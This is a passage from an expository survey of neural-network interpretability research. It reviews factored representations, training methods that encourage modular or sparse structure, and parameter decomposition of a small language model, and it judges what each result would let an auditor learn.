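Two papers from November 2026 test what follows if a network does have a unified representation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Their simplest case is the function y = |x|, which is symmetrical about zero. They built one network by hand to compute

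|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and trained others of the same size from scratch. They then trained every network on positive values of x only, towards a shallower slope and back again, for 20 rounds, and measured the error on the negative values.

The hand-built network forgot far less, as long as the slope changed in small steps. The hand-built network forgot more than the ordinary networks when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not fit its symmetry. Tests with Picbreeder's skull, butterfly and apple showed the same pattern. The evolved networks kept the rest of the picture intact while they learned a change such as an opening mouth, but they degraded like the ordinary networks when the new target had an X painted on one side of the skull. Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased forgetting, even though all the original weights were still available.

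A unified representation thus differs from separate storage. In the hand-built network, both sides of the function depend on shared weights, so training on one side can change the other. The researchers can predict this change because it follows a rule they know. An auditor could use that predictability only after finding the rule, and would still have to check whether a planned correction fits it.

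Picbreeder's networks needed human breeders, so the approach would matter little for other systems unless training could produce similar representations. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and giving the first network a better training score when its activity is easy to compress. In picture-drawing networks, this produced units that followed the picture's symmetry more closely.

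Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learning division modulo 97. With the method, the median run reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Faster learning suggests a better internal representation of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether skills are stored separately, and this transformer had only one skill to learn.

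### Separate directions in a transformer

A different 2026 result suggests that order can arise without special training. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated text-like sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. They trained a transformer to predict the next token, giving it only the token sequences.

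To predict well, the network must keep track of what the past reveals about each process. It could track all the combinations jointly or each process separately. If process n has a state with dₙ dimensions, the two options need

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions

separate: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

Tracking five processes of three dimensions each takes 242 numbers if they are tracked jointly and 10 if they are tracked separately. Separate tracking loses no information as long as the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the current token, each process changes independently of the others.

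During training, the network's activity shrank until about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of its variation. Tracking the processes jointly would have needed 135 by the same measure. The network represented each process in its own set of directions, at right angles to those for the other processes. The main network was 120 units wide, too narrow for the full joint representation, but a network 480 units wide behaved similarly, so lack of room does not explain the result. When Shai and colleagues made the processes impossible to separate exactly, the network still began by representing them separately and added dimensions later, as further training rewarded the extra accuracy.

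This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, who don't claim that gradient descent always mixes independent things. The settings also differ greatly. Their network was trained to copy a single picture, while the transformers learned from many sequences whose sources the experimenters had designed to be separable, or nearly so. Ordinary language may have far more independent factors than a network has dimensions, in which case superposition is likely.

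The two papers also measure different things. Shai and colleagues located the information about each process in the network's activity, while the skull comparison concerned how the weights build up an answer. Separate directions need not be separate units, as with the coordinates that Saha and colleagues found. Separate directions also do not rule out fracture. Three of the five hidden processes were of the same kind, and their neat arrangement in the activity could come from one mechanism that updates all three or from three mechanisms that do the same job.

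## Training small networks to keep their parts apart

The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained separated their hidden processes on their own, but an auditor can't assume other networks will. An engineer can build boundaries into a network, or reward them during training, and then check whether each part learns its own function. Most such experiments use small networks and simple tasks, because the researcher then knows what the functions are.

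### Two subnetworks and the links between them

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network whose structural modularity they could set exactly. It has two subnetworks of 100 units each. Every unit connects to every other unit in its own subnetwork, and the number of connections between the subnetworks can range from 1 to 10,000 in each direction. Each subnetwork receives its own handwritten digit. If the digits are both odd or both even, the network must output one subnetwork's digit, and otherwise it must output the other's. The subnetworks need to exchange only whether their digits are odd or even, so each could specialise in recognising its own digit.

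If p is the share of possible links between the subnetworks that actually exist, the structural modularity score for this design is

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

This is 0 when every link exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the links disappear.

Specialisation was harder to measure, because neither subnetwork ever had to recognise a digit alone during training. Béna and Goodman used three measures. One passes a subnetwork's output through a bottleneck of five units and retrains only the connections after it to recognise one of the digits. The bottleneck matters, since a retrained readout with access to all 100 units did very well even when the subnetwork's own weights were random. Another learns a mask that keeps the 5 per cent of weights most useful for recognising a digit, and counts how many of them lie in each subnetwork. The last measures how similar a subnetwork's activity is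 across inputs that share one digit. Each gives a score M for the subnetwork's own digit and another for its neighbour's, and the two combine as

specialisation = (M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other)

If a subnetwork recognised its own digit 90 per cent of the time and the other digit 30 per cent of the time, it would score 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

All three measures of specialisation rose as the links became scarcer, but mostly when few were left. The bottleneck and activity measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, with fewer than 1 per cent of the possible links present. The mask measure began to rise sooner, but rose little until Q was about 0.4, with 11 per cent of the links present. Networks with a Q of 0.35, which looks highly modular, could show little or no specialisation.

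The published version of this work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), again concludes that separate wiring does not in general guarantee separate jobs. Specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network was very short of resources. It also varied over time within a network, depending on when information crossed between the modules and how much could cross. An auditor who measured specialisation at one moment might therefore get a different result a few steps later.

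A network may not divide into separate parts even when its task has two independent halves. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to hold two unrelated items in memory. Their units responded to a mixture of both items unless training also penalised the information shared by two groups of units. With that penalty, the groups first developed different functions and only later developed separate wiring.

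### Rewarding clusters in the weights

Filan and colleagues not only measured clusters but also trained simple fully connected networks to have more of them, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a different reward and looked more closely at what the clusters do. They divide the units on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters and define clusterability as

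C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the usual error minus λC, where λ sets how much clusterability is worth. A matrix with four inputs and four outputs shows how this works:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

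Suppose one cluster holds inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 1 and 2, and the other cluster holds the rest. The squared weights inside the clusters add up to 20. Four weights of 1 cross between the clusters and add 4, so C = 20/24, or about 0.83. If training halves those four weights, C rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. But the crossing weights still make up 2 of the 14 units of total absolute weight, or 14 per cent. Because C uses squares, it penalises strong links between clusters heavily and weak ones very little.

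Ordinary training produced little clusterability. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best clustering method gave C = 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.24 with four clusters, just under the chance level of 0.25. Its score rose to 0.97 after two more passes through training data with the new reward.

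Even when C is 0.97, which looks like near-complete separation, the weak links between clusters may together hold a substantial share of the total weight. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the positions in a matrix lie between clusters. For C to be 0.97, a typical weight there must be about a ninth the size of a typical weight inside a cluster. If the two sets of weights have a similar spread of sizes, about a quarter of the total weight is still between clusters. Béna and Goodman's subnetworks stayed entangled with a smaller share of links than that, although their score counts links regardless of strength.

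Golechha and colleagues tested the reward on fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 network, small transformers for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. Before training, they divided each layer into equal blocks (usually four) of neighbouring units. Starting from better clusters helped only early in training. The transformer solved modular addition perfectly with every component fully clustered. Gemma, which they trained on chemistry questions, did worse with the reward than without it.

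To see what the clusters did, the researchers ran networks with only one cluster switched on, and then with only one switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But when ordinary networks were divided into blocks, some of those blocks also specialised in particular classes, so the specialisation cannot be attributed to the reward. In Gemma, clusters did not specialise in categories of chemistry problem with or without the reward. The GPT-2 results are difficult to use because the paper interprets them in opposite ways. The main text says that only one or two clusters can solve most examples alone in the clustered model, while an appendix says the same chart shows that three of the four often can.

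The reward for clustering made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that the network did not need and counted what was left. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average, so clustering reduced their size by more than a third. By their count, the reward acted directly on only 1,024 connections in a network of 271,424 parameters, so they attribute the difference to how the circuits reorganised and not to the loss of those connections. An auditor would have less to read for each class, but smaller circuits can still overlap, and this measurement doesn't show whether removing one would leave the others intact.

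*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier workshop version, was more optimistic. Its abstract reports that clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. Of those three claims, the later version keeps "smaller" as a benefit of the training. It finds that clusters in ordinary networks also differ in the classes they handle, and concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". This change is a good reason to read the later version first, and to distrust any claim of specialisation made without results from an ordinary network.

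Clustering also reduces a layer's capacity, at least in theory. A layer of n units has room for about e^(cn) nearly independent directions, where c depends on how much overlap is tolerable. Splitting it into four separate groups leaves room for only about 4e^(cn/4). Golechha and colleagues present this as an advantage, since researchers looking for features would have fewer places to search. It is also the loss of shared capacity we would expect from the argument for superposition.

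### Charging for long connections

Ordinary networks lack the pressure towards local clusters that costly long connections put on brains, so one can shuffle the units in a layer without changing anything that training measures. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, removed this symmetry with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give every unit a position in space and minimise

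error + λ · Σ d · |w|

where w is the weight of a connection and d is its length. (Each unit's adjustable offset also carries a small charge.) A weight of 2 between units that are 3 apart costs 6, and the same weight between units that are 1 apart costs 2. Training can get stuck with an important connection that happens to be long, so every few hundred steps the method also tries swapping the positions of units within a layer. A swap leaves the network's answers unchanged and shortens the connections.

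For some tasks the result is easy to see in a drawing of the connections. One network had to calculate two formulas from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

One network divided into two parallel parts, each using only the inputs its formula needs. Another network had to return x₁², then x₁² + x₂², then x₁² + x₂² + x₃². It calculated each square once and reused it, unlike the networks of Csordás and colleagues that learned the same addition twice. Penalizing connections can therefore encourage sharing as well as separation, depending on which needs less wiring.

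Training for separation lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent and left it at 100 per cent on several toy tasks. Errors on the formulas started very low, but rose by about a quarter for the pair above and roughly eightfold and elevenfold for two others.

Liu and colleagues relied mainly on drawings, but for modular addition they also switched parts of the network off. The network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and it formed three visibly separate groups during training. Removing one group lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the group. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. The comparison is loose, because a committee of three can usually lose a member and still reach the right decision, whereas this network needed all three groups for most of its answers. All three groups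 served the same skill, so an auditor who assumed that each one performed a different task would have been wrong.

The groups also varied from one training run to the next. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth noticeably changed the connections near the output, although the overall tree shape remained. Liu and colleagues describe all of this work as small-scale and leave open whether the method would help with large language models.

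### Modules that steer

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used a related penalty in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions to take. Their agents moved around small grids. The first task was to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, the second was the same in three dimensions, and the third was to go to the correct one of two keys. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

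Soligo and colleagues replaced the penalty d|w| with roughly log(1 + d|w|), which favours having fewer connections. At a distance of 1, the original penalty is 2 for either two weights of 1 or one weight of 2. The logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight. After most of the training, they deleted the weakest weights and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

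An algorithm then identified the modules, so nobody had to pick them out by eye. It scores a grouping higher when less connection weight leaves each group and when the groups better match those found from the units' activity. Agreement between the algorithm's groups and the activity-based groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 with a weak penalty to about 0.8 with a strong one. The algorithm partly selects for this agreement, but it did so at every penalty strength, so the increase still suggests that the penalty made the networks' wiring and activity match more closely. In the ordinary networks that Lange and colleagues studied, even two methods of grouping units by activity often produced different groups.

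The modules matched directions of movement. To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its weights to a large negative number, then watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional network, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves from 36 to 6 per cent of all moves. In a network for the key task, disabling one module reduced vertical moves from 51 to 2 per cent, and disabling the other reduced horizontal moves from 49 to 3 per cent.

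Soligo and colleagues add that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the share of moves that ended in a collision, and infer that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an agent that wanders for longer has fewer collisions per move even if its decisions are no better. When the three-dimensional agent lost the module for forward and backward moves, its success rate fell from 77 to 40 per cent, and well over 90 per cent of its moves in the other directions led to neither success nor failure.

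At the penalty strength where modules first became visible, success was 11.4 per cent lower in the flat obstacle task, 12.5 per cent lower in the three-dimensional one and only 0.8 per cent lower in the key task. The penalty in the key task was weak, however, and an example network trained at that strength was only partly separated. Disabling one module nearly eliminated vertical moves, but disabling the other only reduced horizontal moves from 50 to 28 per cent. The more cleanly separated key network was trained with a penalty six times as strong and succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes, compared with 99 per cent for the less separated one. However strong the penalty was, both modules continued to use the input that identifies the correct key, because both needed it.

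The clearest gain for an auditor came from a network with just one module. An agent trained to play Pong kept a strong connection to the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a useful clue in training but would mislead the agent against anyone who played differently. Earlier researchers had found this flaw by another method. Soligo and colleagues could see it in the network's connections, and when they retrained the agent without that input, it played nearly as well. Since the network had only one module, the benefit came from having few connections (as few as 37 parameters, down from 435), not from separating skills.

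### Making groups of neurons compete

The clusterability reward and the penalties for connection length act on weights, whereas the method in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) acts on the modules' activity. It divides a layer into modules, usually four, and keeps only the most strongly active module on for each image. The network learns to sort photographs into 100 classes. The class labels are used to train it to classify, but they don't directly determine which module is chosen.

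Without a counterweight, one module would soon take every image, since the module that wins more often also learns more. The training objective therefore includes the term

average H(qᵢ) − H(q̄)

where qᵢ describes how image i divides its preference among the modules, q̄ is the average over all images, and H is entropy, which is 0 for a definite choice and largest for an even split. With two images and two modules, there are three simple cases. If each image splits its preference evenly, the term is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If both images choose the same module, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If they choose different modules, it is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, the lowest possible value. Training therefore favours definite choices that differ between images.

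On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the competition method reached 57.84 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.77 for ordinary training and 57.67 for the clusterability reward of Golechha and colleagues. Rossigneux and Haroun also measured how much the choice of module reveals about an image's class. With four modules, the maximum score is 1.39. The competition method scored 0.65, the clusterability reward 0.05 and ordinary training 0.04. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

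These scores show that modules and classes go together, but not that the network depends on the match. To test that, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, switched off one module at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that module's own classes with the loss on all the others. They ran the same test on the second and third of the network's fully connected layers, with one training run for each method:

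| Training | Layer | Drop on own classes (points) | Drop on other classes (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clusterability reward | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Competition | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clusterability reward | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |

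In the second layer, competition barely beat ordinary training on this difference, even though its modules carried far more information about the class. One likely reason is that the test assigns each class to the block of units most active for it, and removing that block should hurt the class more than others even in a network not trained to have modules. Competition still reduced the damage to other classes from about 22 points to 11, and its advantage was clear in the third layer. Even so, an auditor removing one module's classes would lose a good deal of accuracy elsewhere.

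The clusterability reward did surprisingly well here, given that Golechha and colleagues found no extra specialisation. But its modules handled very uneven numbers of classes. In the third layer, one module was the main one for 86 of the 100 classes, so switching it off disables most of what that layer does. The modules trained by competition were each the main module for 23 to 28 classes.

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with all modules active and chose a single module only at test time. The modules still matched classes but did not work reliably alone, because each had learned to depend on the others. Competition in the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy from 58.80 to 57.16 per cent, while competition in the second or third layer raised it slightly. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that the early features are too general to divide among modules. Similar results on two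 larger image networks show that the method can transfer, but most of the experiments divide only one layer and leave all earlier layers shared.

### Why the results differ

Some tasks are easier to separate than others. Moving vertically and moving horizontally depend on different coordinates and lead to different actions, so a network loses little by handling them separately. The same is true of two formulas with no inputs in common. Recognising ships and recognising aeroplanes are harder to separate, since both may depend on a pointed front end. Golechha and colleagues suggest this as a reason why one of their clusters helped with both. Modular addition has no obvious halves, and penalising connections in a network trained on it produced parts that depended on one another. This pattern fits Béna and Goodman's 2025 finding that specialisation requires separable features.

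The methods also differ in how strongly they restrict connections. Soligo and colleagues penalised connections all the way from input to output, and their networks lost about 90 per cent or more of their parameters. That is close to the severe shortage in which Béna and Goodman saw specialisation. The clusterability reward removes links between blocks but leaves each block densely connected. In the CIFAR-10 network it applied to only a small fraction of the parameters, so information could mix freely in the layers around the clusters.

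A reward for separate wiring also doesn't push a module to specialise in one kind of input. Competition between modules does, much as Jacobs and colleagues got experts to specialise by changing how they scored the answers. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that their clusters may divide the network at the wrong level of detail. A cluster might specialise in a subtask that doesn't correspond to a class of photograph or a topic in chemistry, and their tests wouldn't detect it.

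The studies also used different baselines. Soligo and colleagues disabled modules only in networks trained with their penalty, so their results show that those modules control movement but not how much the penalty contributed. Golechha and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, as did Rossigneux and Haroun, and in both studies arbitrary blocks of units already showed some specialisation. An auditor who learns that switching off a module removes a skill should therefore ask what switching off blocks of the same size does in an ordinary network.

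## Finding separate mechanisms in the weights

A block of units may be the wrong thing to switch off, because one mechanism can use a few weights from many units. Researchers have looked for smaller parts in the weights in two ways. One approach splits the weights of an ordinary trained dense network into a sum of simpler pieces. The other trains networks with so few connections that a person can follow them one by one. If either approach worked well enough, auditors could separate a network's mechanisms even if nobody had built modules into it.

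### Splitting the weights into a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a fact a network has learned, such as that the sky is blue, can involve many neurons in several layers and still be a single part of the network. They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and suggest that a single direction in the space of such lists holds the fact. Changing the weights along that direction should alter the output on inputs that require the fact and have no effect on other inputs. The approach is similar to looking for better coordinates in a network's activity, but it looks for them in the weights.

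Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from Braun and colleagues, splits a network's weights into parameter components, which are sets of weights that add up to the originals. The method aims to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few as possible on any one input. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, then keeps the k components with the highest estimates and adjusts them until they reproduce the output without the rest.

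The method worked on toy networks but was hard to scale. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients often misjudge what a part contributes. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by cutting each weight matrix into much smaller pieces and learning which ones each input needs. They write a matrix W as

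W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each U and V is a list of numbers that gives a direction. A piece measures how far the incoming activity lies along its V and writes that amount along its U. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it find mechanisms in superposition.

For every input, a set of small trained networks gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies piece c by a strength

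m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength, including zero, and a piece with importance 0.4 can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The rebuilt network should give nearly the same output whatever the random numbers are. The full objective is to minimise

(1/N) Σ (W − Σ U_cV_cᵀ)² + β₁ · D_all + β₂ · D_layer + β₃ · Σ |g_c|^p

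The first term makes the pieces add up to the N original weights. D_all is the difference between the original output and the output with random strengths in every layer. D_layer is the same difference with random strengths in one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalizes importance, because otherwise training could rate every piece as fully important. The power p shapes this penalty, and the three β values set how much each term counts.

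The random strengths test whether the network can do without the unimportant pieces in any combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why removing them all at once isn't enough. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Testing with random strengths counts both as important. It also rules out inventing a separate component for each training example, with weights that give the right output for that example alone. Keeping only the matching component would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the network works. When the other components can switch on at random strengths, they ruin the output.

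The rule also helps when two groups of units can each do addition alone. A decomposition that follows the rule can't rate both groups as unimportant, because removing both at once would stop the network from adding. But it could rate only one of them as important, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a part rated unimportant can't do the task.

### A case with a known answer

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on a small network that passes five features through a layer of two units and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns. Each column is an arrow on a plane, and the five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The features are in superposition, so switching off either unit would affect most of them. The right answer is five pieces, each with one column of the matrix and zeros elsewhere:

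W = [w₁ 0 0 0 0] + [0 w₂ 0 0 0] + … + [0 0 0 0 w₅]

To see why the objective favours the five columns, suppose that only feature 3 is active, at strength 0.8. The two units receive 0.8 · w₃. The other four columns are multiplied by zero, so removing any of them changes nothing. One piece has importance 1 and the rest have importance 0, for a total penalty of 1. Splitting the matrix into its two rows would also give simple pieces that add up to W, but almost every feature would need both rows, for a penalty of 2. The columns therefore have the lower penalty when one feature is active, the two splits tie when two are active, and the rows have the lower penalty when three are. Finding the right pieces depends on features being sparse, as superposition itself does.

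Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their stochastic method 20 components. Five each matched one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five pointed in the same directions as the original columns to three decimal places, and their average length was 99.3 per cent of the original, compared with about 90 per cent for the attribution-based method. The stochastic method also found the right components in a network with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

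### Taking a language model apart

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random strengths seldom produce the most damaging combination, so the new version also searches for the strengths that change the output most and trains against those. It adds a penalty for pieces that many inputs need, because a single piece can otherwise combine unrelated mechanisms. Even so, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming activity was strongly positive or strongly negative.

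The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices (MLPs are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time), but not the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. Of the 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text.

The rebuilt model's prediction error was close to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues also worked out how much of the original training it took to reach each error:

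| Pieces in use | Prediction error | Share of original training compute that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because the last, small improvements in a language model take most of its training. The important pieces alone make a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, so an auditor who studied only those pieces might miss what the original learned later.

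The worst-case test gave poorer results. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the rebuilt model's predictions were from the original's, on a scale where 0 means identical. They searched for the most damaging combination of strengths for the pieces, but the search could only weaken pieces that the method had rated as less than fully important. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a long enough search can exploit faint interference from pieces that normally do nothing, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

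### What the pieces explain

To explain a single prediction, the researchers kept the pieces that mattered for it and traced their influence on one another. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One path begins with pieces in the lowest layer that respond to "princess", and attention in the top layer carries this information to the position of "lost". Removing the last piece on this path makes "his" the top prediction. A second path begins at "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun after a verb.

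With everything else off, six pieces along these paths give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the complete model. When the researchers instead set the omitted pieces to the strengths that lowered this probability most, it fell below 0.0005. A selection they trained to withstand this test needed 150 pieces, and the worst case still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer alone, but the complete model also has to suppress paths that lead to other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think much earlier research on circuits has the same weakness, which would make the circuits it found look simpler than they are.

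They also studied how the model closes an angle bracket. Removing two pieces reduced the probability of the correct closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model gave more probability to other closing marks, such as round brackets. The model could still detect that something was open but could no longer identify which mark would close it, so this seemingly single skill has at least two separable steps.

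To test whether they could correct the model's behavior, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The piece responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and has little effect on colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edit worked, but a small trained add-on to the same matrix did better when trained on 947 examples. When trained on 10, the add-on disrupted nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disrupted text in general more. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for them, so the result is little evidence of how well such edits would work on skills that share pieces.

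### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse transformers to predict Python code, which avoided the need to decompose a dense network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end of training.

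A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. To check whether limiting connections produced smaller circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. They gave a switch to every node in the network, meaning every neuron, attention channel, and place where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that carry information between layers. They then used training to search for the fewest nodes that could keep the error on a task down to a set level. Nodes that were switched off stayed at their average activity.

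One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
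3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive signal leads to a double mark and a negative signal to a single one.

Gao and colleagues applied the same pruning method to a sparse model and a dense model that had the same error after pretraining. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Removing a sparse circuit from the complete network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. These tests don't measure how much removing a circuit harms other skills. In the quotation circuit, the two neurons and two attention channels that perform the task have 41 connections. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the rest may serve other behaviour.

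Another circuit in the sparse model decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than one bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. The sparse model also made mistakes when a comment before a flat list contained an unmatched bracket, as the circuit suggested it would. Such an explanation is useful to an auditor because it points to faults outside the ordinary test cases.

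A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

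The researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. In the quotation task, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that an auditor might study a sparse copy to learn about a dense model that takes less compute to run.

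### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short program.

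To score a rule, the researchers kept the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose the model's error is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives an error of 2.001, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the weight's effect. If keeping it only in the other places gives 2.009, those places recover 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which are both 0.9 here. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover the weight's whole effect without explaining where the weight matters.

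The researchers tested one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
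|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The story models are the best comparison because they share a design and training text. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable short description from 1.5 to 9.6 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. On the strictest measure, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in either sparse model had no reliable short description. About a quarter of the weights whose removal had the largest effects did have one.

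The test samples weights only from the MLP layers. It covers when a weight matters but not what it does, so a successful rule could show an auditor where to look without explaining the calculation. A weight with no short rule may still be explainable, because it may contribute to several mechanisms that each have a simple description, as the matrices in parameter decomposition do.

### Whether the pieces could replace built-in modules

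A weight matrix has many exact decompositions, so an auditor needs to know whether a method would find the same parts again. Results on the toy networks are mixed: the stochastic method can separate mechanisms that different inputs use, but its split between parts that always work together is arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues added a matrix to their five-feature network that simply passes on the activity of its two units. The method correctly found two pieces in this matrix, but pieces along any two directions at right angles would add up to the same matrix. Every input needs both pieces, so the data provide no basis for choosing one pair over another.

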